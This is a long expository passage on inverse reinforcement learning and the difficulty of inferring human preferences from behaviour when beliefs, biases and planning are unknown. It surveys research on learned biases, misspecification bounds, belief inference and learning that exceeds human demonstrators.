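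They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Given a program for the simplest pair that fits the commuter, a few extra lines of code apply the pair's planner to its reward function and produce the commuter's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance by writing "reward 1 for whatever the policy does". So the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the one for the simplest pair.

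To conclude that Occam's razor misleads the observer, they also need the intended pair, the one that matches human judgements about what the commuter wants and gets wrong, to be much longer. They conjecture that it is, mainly because it has to include a detailed account of human bias. Psychologists have found, for example, that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for things. A full account would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

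But the intended pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program that produces the commuter's behaviour runs the commuter's real planner on the commuter's real reward function. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so the shortest way to write one would include the real planner and the real reward, plus a few lines to convert them into the degenerate form. Someone who searched through programs in order of length would then find the intended pair first.

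The same trick produces absurd rival theories in physics. For example, a theory could treat a complete list of everything that ever happens as the universe's "initial conditions" and have a single "law" that reads out the list. Someone who had written down the true laws and initial conditions could specify this theory in only a few more lines, but few physicists would conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws of nature.

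Armstrong and Mindermann's remarks about bias suggest an answer. From the intended pair, one can calculate how far the commuter's action in each situation fell short of the best one. The pair therefore contains the commuter's biases as well as the behaviour, whereas the degenerate pairs give the same amount of bias in every situation. Unless some short program can extract the biases from the behaviour, a pair that contains both must take longer to describe than the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a program, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat thousands of years of argument about rationality as evidence, but not proof, that nobody will.

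This answer doesn't quite meet the objection. If the shortest program for the behaviour runs the real planner on the real reward, the record of biases adds nothing to its length. The disagreement is then about what the shortest program for a human being looks like, which nobody knows. It might well simulate something like a brain, with many interacting parts and none of them marked "reward". Somebody would still have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

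The argument also depends on the choice of computer language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair, so that no pair would be simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations such as flipping a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. The NeurIPS referee added that "a few lines" might be many. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so "among the simplest" could then include an enormous number of pairs. The referee still thought that the central claim probably held.

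The right explanation of the commuter feels short to most people because they already have a sense of what other people are trying to do. Writing that sense out as code would take a very long program. A language with it built in would make the intended pair short too, but the language's designer would have supplied the missing judgement.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent planner still looks as simple as before, since it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a planner that is indifferent on some days of the week and greedy on the others could split the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion was required.

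### What is left of the argument

The degenerate pairs are less of a threat than they look, because anyone can rule them out by hand. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, a reader proposed a simple test. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves with it, so any reward function that rates the stabbing at least as highly as the sandwich must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions were easy to reject this way. But he thought a great many wrong ones would remain, and that anyone who kept adding tests until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, and sketched a scoring rule that would combine a set of good and bad examples with a preference for simplicity. Somebody would still have to choose those examples, using their own sense of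 what people obviously want.

The negated pair is harder to dismiss by appeal to simplicity, and this doesn't depend on the conjecture about the intended pair. Engineers write the same problem either as maximising a reward or as minimising a cost, and neither takes noticeably more code. The small assumption that people tend to get more of what they want rather than less is enough to rule out the negated pair. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

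The comparison with physics also fails once someone acts on the theory. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory to design a working satellite. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine that maximises one may destroy what the person values according to the other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects more generally that it isn't evident why simplicity should matter to policy choices at all.

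So the theorem that any reward fits some planner holds, as does the point about the sign, but the stronger claim that the simplest pair of planner and reward will be a bad one is still a conjecture. Whether it is true may not matter much in practice. Even if the intended pair were the simplest, an observer who found a simple pair could not confirm from the person's behaviour that it was the right one, because rival pairs predict the same behaviour.

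### Learning the biases from data

Theorems of this kind often matter little for real machine learning, where programmers always build in some assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a machine could learn a person's biases along with their rewards. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that errors are random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that made this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

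Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They chose a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. Training can adjust the network, the rewards or both until the policy matches the demonstrator's.

The researchers assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to get around the theorem, so they tried two further assumptions. In the known-rewards setting, the machine was given the demonstrator's reward function as well as their behaviour for some tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards in the others. In the near-optimal setting, the machine was given no rewards. The researchers first trained a network to model the planner by imitating simulated agents that plan perfectly.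 They then adjusted the network and the rewards together, expecting the planner to end up not too far from where it started.

The demonstrators were also simulated, and moved around randomly generated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares had rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about whether its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Two others gave too much weight to nearby rewards. The "naive" one didn't foresee that a small reward along the way would tempt it to stop, while the "sophisticated" one did and took a detour to avoid it. Six more were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added.

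Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions after the maze's walls had moved. The prediction column below averages their figures for the twelve demonstrators.

| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
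|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% | 69% |

The bottom row is a small demonstration of Christiano's point. Without either extra assumption, the machine predicted behaviour better than any other method for each of the twelve demonstrators, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. It had found a planner and a reward that together produced the right actions, but the reward alone had little to do with what the demonstrator wanted.

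Learning the biases improved on assuming Boltzmann rationality by about 10 points with known rewards and 7 without. Much of this gain came from robustness. The method that assumed a perfect planner earned between 83% and 88% with the demonstrators that had no noise, but only 8.5% with the one whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. This was presumably because it had to treat every random slip as something the demonstrator wanted.

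Unfortunately, using a neural network lost about as much reward as learning the biases gained. All the methods in the table used the same kind of network to keep the comparison fair. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the algorithm earned 98.1% of the possible reward on the perfect demonstrator, compared with 87% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. It also beat both of them on every biased demonstrator without noise, although it made no allowance for bias. Their abstract describes the benefit of learning biases as "dwarfed" by the loss, which is a little strong given these averages. Exact planning did not always do well, however, and earned only 8.7% on the noisy but otherwise perfect demonstrator.

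The machine infers rewards by working backwards through the planner, so a poor planner can lead it to infer the wrong ones. If the network can't account for a distant reward being worth a long walk, the machine has to attribute the walk to some reward that isn't there. The network made only ten rounds of calculation, and paths through a 14-by-14 maze can be longer than ten steps. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he thought ten rounds were too few for the network to represent perfect planning exactly.

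Shah also told Filan that he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. He said the score depended mostly on identifying the best square in the maze, which makes it a rather forgiving test. No human took part in the experiment, so it can't show whether real people's biases are regular enough for a network to learn.

### Later attempts

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the problems with the planner by leaving it out. They train a network on many examples of behaviour, each labelled with the true reward, to infer the reward from new behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, this performs close to the maximum. On simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations, it recovers the reward about as accurately as those demonstrations allow. In principle, the behaviour needn't be an attempt at the task, so the network could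 learn what someone means when they point.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method gives the best possible estimate, if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The method removes the neural planner's errors but still needs known rewards. These are easy to get in a laboratory, where the experimenter can tell people which object to pick up. It is much less clear who could provide the correct labels for what people want from their careers or cities.

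Other researchers keep an explicit model of error and make it more flexible. A commuter who drives straight over potholes may not mind them, or may not have noticed them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) handles this ambiguity by asking for extra demonstrations in which the person pays attention to the neglected feature, and by giving each feature its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each response that people judge. Earlier methods set β by the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback or the scenario, so they gave less weight to every judgement in a scenario that invites bias, including the sound ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy is fixed. That assumption would be wrong for a commuter in their first week who is still trying out both roads.

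Knowing a person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the optimist than from the rational person. But an observer who thought the optimist was rational might wrongly conclude that they don't mind falling into the hole.

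### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

All these methods work because somebody has given the machine an assumption about the person that it could not have learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They cover which reward functions people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They still hope that a few minimal assumptions would allow a machine to infer the rest from data.

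One possible way to tell preferences from mistakes is to assume that people are nearly optimal at what they do. Shah and colleagues showed that this assumption helps a lot in a maze, but it is less convincing for saving for retirement. Another is to treat apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, in the kind of environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to do in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

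An observer could also look at how a person arrives at a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to win his affection and hope to flatter him by losing to him. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling makes sense under either, depending on whether she judges Bob's cards by the odds or by his confident manner. Her call can't show which reward she is after, but an observer who could read her thought process might see whether she was calculating probabilities or studying Bob. The observer would need to know what the signals in Alice's brain stand for, which is itself a hard problem.

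Even a complete description of someone's inner workings might not be enough to tell their preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong's informal version describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a different one. That is the agent's entire program, so there is nothing more to discover about it. The switch might be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, it might remove a constraint that had been stopping it all along, or it might change which button the agent enjoys pressing. The correct description would matter a great deal if a machine could operate such switches on people, because the machine could make people easy to satisfy by changing what they do.

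The most natural source of normative assumptions is probably people's own judgement. People constantly decide that someone didn't mean to do something, will regret it, or has been fooled, and they often agree with each other. If behaviour alone can't support these conclusions, people must be relying on shared assumptions. A machine could try to learn those assumptions by asking people which actions are mistakes. It could also use unprompted reactions, such as a commuter swearing after missing an exit.

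These judgements vary, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two cases in which a machine explains people's behaviour by assuming that some failing hides their preference. In the first, someone drinks a lot of coffee, and the machine concludes that they would rather not, but can't wake up without it. In the second, the machine observes that people who try heroin go on to behave as though they want it very much, and concludes that everyone who has never tried it is making a mistake. Nearly everyone would reject the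 conclusion about heroin, but people would disagree about the coffee, and a coffee drinker might answer differently before and after breakfast.

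## What follows when the model is wrong about a person's beliefs or biases?

Another commuter might also take the river road on 88% of mornings without caring about the view (v = 0). She once sat behind an accident on the highway and has believed ever since that the highway takes 50 minutes. Given that belief, the highway is worth −5 to her and the river road −3, so with β = 1 the probability that she takes the river road is e⁻³ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.88. A commuter who loves the river (v = 3) and knows the true driving times takes the river road with the same probability.

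We can't use the log of drives to tell these two people apart, yet they need different help. The mistaken commuter would gain 1 every morning by taking the highway, while the river lover would lose 2. An onlooker who assumes everybody knows the driving times will conclude that v is 3 in both cases, and a machine that acts on this conclusion will keep driving the mistaken commuter along the river.

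Many other explanations fit equally well. If the commuter believes that the highway takes h minutes, the log odds of taking the river road are v − 3 + 0.1h. A frequency of 88% fixes this sum at 2, but does not determine v or h individually.

| Believed highway time | v | Road that is really better for this person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (true) | 3 | River, by 2 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | River, by 1 |
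| 40 minutes | 1 | Neither |
| 50 minutes | 0 | Highway, by 1 |
| 60 minutes | −1 | Highway, by 2 |

Changing the roads may not help tell the two commuters apart. If roadworks add ten minutes to the river road and both commuters know about it, both drop to taking that road 73% of the time. A sign showing the highway's true driving time would distinguish them, if they believed it. The mistaken commuter would drop to 27%, while the river lover would stay at 88%.

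Economists have long known that a person's choices reveal their preferences only if you know their beliefs. Rawat and Rust say their field tries to infer a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to, all from the same behaviour. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns, but the person's choice probabilities supply only ten numbers. Economists usually fill most of the gap by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. In the commuter's case, they could then measure the actual driving times and treat them as what the commuter believes. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and the onlooker went wrong by making it.

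Assuming that people have rational expectations can affect public policy. Rawat and Rust describe a model that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The model was then used to calculate that a lower purchase tax and a higher petrol tax would leave most Danes better off. If buyers misjudged how much petrol they would use, a model that assumes rational expectations would treat the misjudgement as a taste for certain cars, and the calculated benefits would be wrong.

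### Learning beliefs when the goal is known

If an observer knows what someone wants, that person's choices can reveal what they believe. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, an observer can infer from the directions in which they serve how they think each direction affects their chances.

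Thick fog creates a similar case in the commuting example. It hides the view, so v no longer affects anyone's choice. If the fog slows neither road, the river lover takes the river road on only 27% of foggy mornings, while the mistaken commuter still takes it on 88%. The onlooker can infer from this that the mistaken commuter believes the highway takes 50 minutes, then use the clear mornings to work out that v is 0 for that commuter. Asking the commuter how long the highway takes would be quicker, provided the commuter acts on the figure they give.

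Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use the same two steps to help people who misunderstand a set of controls. They assume that a user's actions would be nearly optimal if the controls worked the way the user thinks they do. Their algorithm first observes the user on tasks with known goals and looks for the beliefs about the controls that make the user's actions most probable under the exponential formula. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers what the user wants in new tasks.

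One known task isn't enough to learn what a user believes about the controls. If the user only ever steers towards one target, the observer can explain everything by supposing that the user thinks every button leads there. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain how the user steers towards each one. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that users expect each button to do something that at least one button really does. The algorithm can in principle work without known goals, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn. The theorem that any reward fits some planner suggests why.

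In a simulated maze, a standard IRL method failed to learn the rewards of a user with false beliefs about the controls, but succeeded when it used an estimate of those beliefs learned in an earlier step. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues used this finding to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system computed where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to there.

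With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could have been chance.

Because nobody can check the players' beliefs directly, Reddy and colleagues take the better landings as evidence that the algorithm had learned those beliefs fairly accurately. But the assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. A lesson about gravity would do little for those people, though it would help a player with false beliefs.

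### Actions, information and long-term plans

Besides overlooking a person's false beliefs, an observer can misjudge what the person can do, what they know and what they are planning. Steinhardt and Evans discuss these errors in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL.

An observer who overestimates what someone can do will infer strange preferences. Suppose the commuter rides a moped and mopeds can't use the highway. An observer who doesn't know this will see them take the river road every day and conclude that they love the river.

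It can also be hard to tell whether a movement on film, such as a flinch, counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans point out that IRL can't learn this from the film, which doesn't show the mental processes that connect a person's values to what they do. Computer logs are easier to use because they record exactly what the person saw and clicked. But many people hardly use computers, and a log of clicks reveals little about things like which sports someone enjoys.

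Errors about what a person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an observer who assumes they remember it may conclude that they enjoy resetting it. A similar problem arises when people judge outcomes that they can't fully see.

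*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person lacks full information and has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. It proves that the person's preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can then identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

Uncertainty can help reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Someone who always knew whether it would rain would take an umbrella on exactly the wet days, however much they minded getting wet. If they instead rely on a forecast and take the umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is above 20%, they must mind getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. But this calculation assumes they take the forecast at face value. If they treat a forecast of 20% as 40%,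 they mind getting wet only 1.5 times as much as carrying the umbrella for nothing.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it gets only 98 right. An observer who chooses the model with more correct predictions will then choose the one that is badly wrong about what the person wants.

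The available data makes this worse, because it mostly consists of brief records of many people instead of long records of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to the candidate, or perhaps 6% did and 4% switched away. Some internet companies follow individuals for years, but only online. They might see a student reading course notes every day without seeing the exam or job the notes were for.

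Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of a person's behavior would reveal their plan, since someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys studying. They agree that this is reasonable, but point out that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that predicted words best at the time didn't use that structure.

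### Temptation and procrastination

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. Its example is someone who smokes every day but wishes they didn't. A model that treats this person's errors as random noise could predict the smoking very well and still misunderstand what the person values.

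Their account of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

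In the main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Her behaviour makes sense if she is a naive discounter, who doesn't foresee the temptation.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her, k is 1, and time is measured in steps. At the start, the donut shop on her route is three steps away and the café is five. The donut counts as 10/4, or 2.5, and a café meal worth C counts as C/6, so she heads for the café only if C is above 15. At the donut shop's door, the donut counts as 10 and the meal as C/3, so she stops for the donut only if C is below 30. Her walk therefore shows that she values the café meal 1.5 to 3 times as much as the donut. Evans and colleagues' program similarly concluded that either Alice's choices were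 very noisy, or she was naive and preferred the café, though not by too much.

The program also modeled people who foresee temptation. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop in the area is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The program kept both explanations and computed how they depended on each other. The more certain Beth was that the noodle shop was open, the more likely it was that she wanted to eat there.

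In a third example, someone ate donuts two times out of three and went to the café the other time. The program inferred a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. The probability was higher when the program initially assumed that choices were less noisy. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

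Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain Alice's or Beth's walk, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. This is evidence that the program's explanations of simple stories resemble people's, but not that either set is correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no preferences to check.

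Steinhardt and Evans apply the same idea to procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. The work lowers her utility by 1, finishing raises it by R, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the ninth. After six days, an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident that R is less than 1 and she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, this observer attributes all her behavior to noise and knows little more about R than at the start. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

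### Do small errors stay small?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person's beliefs and biases, so it is important to know which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) study this question.

The commuter example shows that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the river lover has β = 1, but the observer assumes a different value. Seeing the river road chosen 88% of the time, the observer infers that v is 1 + 2/β, using the assumed β. That gives 2 if the assumed β is 2, and 21 if it is 0.1. Any positive β gives the right answer about which road is better today, so the error matters only once conditions change. If roadworks add 15 minutes to the river road, it is still better for someone with v = 3, but not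 for someone with v = 2. By contrast, an error about what the commuter believes can immediately mislead the observer about which road is better, as it did with the commuter who feared the highway.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming theorem and one reassuring one about an observer who picks the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. They measure the human model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They measure the inferred reward's error as the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

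The alarming theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any margin, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the human model's predictions by less than that margin in every situation, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two reward functions under consideration, so it has no limit if the range of possible rewards has none.

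The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose the record contains a steering angle of 12.37 degrees, and people who dislike the river strongly favour angles within a tiny fraction of a degree of it. This hardly affects their driving overall, but it makes the record far more likely to have come from someone who dislikes the river. An observer who doesn't know about the quirk will miss this. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and it does seem contrived.

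The reassuring theorem averages over the records a person might produce, so it doesn't depend on a single unlucky one. It states that

average reward error ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model,

where the second average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions curves as the reward parameters change. It has to be above zero for both the real person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues note that even some simple navigation problems break the condition.

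The guarantee is weak when c is small. For the commuter's choice between two roads, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the river road. For the river lover with β = 1, the curvature is 0.105, so 2/c is at least 19. With β = 0.1, it is only 0.0025, so 2/c is at least 800. A slight error about a person's behaviour can therefore lead to a large error about what they want if their choices barely depend on it.

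Hong and colleagues also show how false beliefs and short-sightedness affect the error in the human model. For false beliefs, they bound this error by a constant times how wrong the beliefs are. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that constant is 100,000, so the bound is uninformative unless the beliefs are almost exactly right.

So small errors in the model of the person lead to small errors in the inferred reward, on average, if the person's behaviour responds steadily and strongly enough to what they want and the model's errors aren't concentrated on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a unique reward function if the human model were correct, which often isn't true, as potential shaping shows. They don't guarantee that a machine will perform well with a slightly wrong reward, because some new environments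 could greatly magnify the error.

The reassuring theorem doesn't help with the commuter who fears the highway. It compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, which is v = 0. At that reward, the onlooker's model predicts the river road on 27% of mornings, but the commuter takes it on 88%, so the model's error is large. The onlooker can't detect this error because the same model with v = 3 fits the log perfectly. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions didn't hold could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

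Encouragingly, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the demonstrator in experiments on three small mazes. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted. The results were similar in Lunar Lander with simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game.

To test this on real behaviour, they collected games from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people, then inferred the reward using different models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the imitation network. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred reward, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the reward.

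In each of these tests, however, the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. That leaves far less room for confusion than a person's whole set of values would. The experimenters also knew the right answer, so they could tell when a model of the human was improving, which is harder for an observer who knows only what people did.

### A better model of planning

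Standard IRL assumes that people consider all future consequences of their actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making a model of real people more realistic. They trained several planners that share a reward function but look different distances ahead. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each situation, so the modelled person can, for example, look less far ahead when a car is close.

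The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted people's next action in traffic scenarios it hadn't been trained on.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
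| Copying actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The more realistic model predicted people much better than standard IRL, but plain copying still predicted them best. The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions. The rewards from the two IRL methods correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, only slightly below the correlation between separate runs of the new method. The standard method's error about foresight may have done little harm to the rewards, or both methods may have made the same mistake, since the inferred rewards were compared with each other and not with what the participants wanted.

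The inferred rewards at least did more than copy behaviour. In all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues examined in the crossing task, the inferred reward favoured moving forward over standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. The model attributed their waiting to planning rather than to a preference for standing still.

It is less clear that the model measured people's real foresight. In the crossing task, the model estimated less variable foresight for more anxious people, but the correlation was weak (−0.295) and no longer statistically significant after accounting for how well they played. More impulsive people shortened their foresight more near cars in one task, though not to a statistically significant degree, and lengthened it more in the other. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should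 change how far ahead they look.

### What behaviour leaves open about a person's picture of the world

An observer may know what someone wants, and know that their beliefs about the present situation are correct, yet be unable to predict what they will do when the situation changes. Suppose two commuters both know that the highway takes 20 minutes, but one blames lorries for the delays and the other blames the traffic lights. They behave the same way until the city bans lorries. Then only the first expects a faster drive, so they may choose different routes.

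Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict in such cases. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that chooses the best action according to its own beliefs about cause and effect. They begin by assuming, generously, that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

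Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure. The system has exact figures for how often patients recover with each treatment, and how often each level of blood pressure occurs alongside recovery. Then doctors start giving patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of cause and effect that both fit all the system's data so far. Under one, the first treatment would now cure 20% of patients and the second 80%. Under the other, the first would cure 80% and the second 40%. An observer can't tell from the system's past behaviour which causal model it uses, or which treatment it will choose.

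Past behaviour narrows what the system may believe about the second treatment's recovery rate to a range from 40 percentage points lower than the first's to 80 points higher. Observing the system in several environments can narrow this range further, and if the whole range is above or below zero, the observer can rule out a treatment. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how.

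Under less generous assumptions, past behaviour rules out less. If the system's beliefs about the present can be slightly wrong, the range widens to between 55 points lower and 88 points higher. If the system pursues a goal similar but not identical to the one the observer can see, the observer can still narrow down what it might do by assuming how closely the two goals are related. Without any such assumption, the system's past behaviour again rules out nothing.

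## Can a machine that learns from people outdo them?

Suppose a machine predicts perfectly how often the commuter takes each road, in any weather and traffic. If it chooses roads at those rates, its choices will be exactly as good as the commuter's. Christiano concluded that a perfectly accurate model of a person takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better, the machine needs more than accurate predictions, and in IRL the addition is the model of human error.

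Machines trained on human behaviour have outdone the people they learned from, sometimes by a wide margin. In each case researchers gave the machine something besides the record of human behaviour, and that addition determined what the machine became better at.

### Mistakes that cancel

Even an expert pilot can't fly a perfect loop, but each attempt may go wrong in a different way. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used this to teach a remote-controlled helicopter aerobatics. Their program treats each flight as a noisy copy of a single, unobserved intended path. It stretches the recordings in time so that matching moments line up, then looks for a path that fits all of them and that a helicopter could physically fly. A plain average wouldn't work, because the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The pilot flew each manoeuvre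 about ten times, and the program typically learned from the best five (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*).

The loops it inferred were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's. In a "tic-toc", the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. The team had repeatedly failed to fly a tic-toc along a path designed by hand. The inferred path worked on the first attempt, and the helicopter clearly outperformed the pilot's demonstrations.

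This only removes errors that differ from moment to moment and from flight to flight. During flips the pilot's helicopter also drifted slowly away from where it started, a steady error that independent noise couldn't explain. Coates and colleagues added a separate term for drift and told the program that a good flip stays in one place and that a vertical loop should lie in a single plane. This advice came from people who knew what the manoeuvres should look like.

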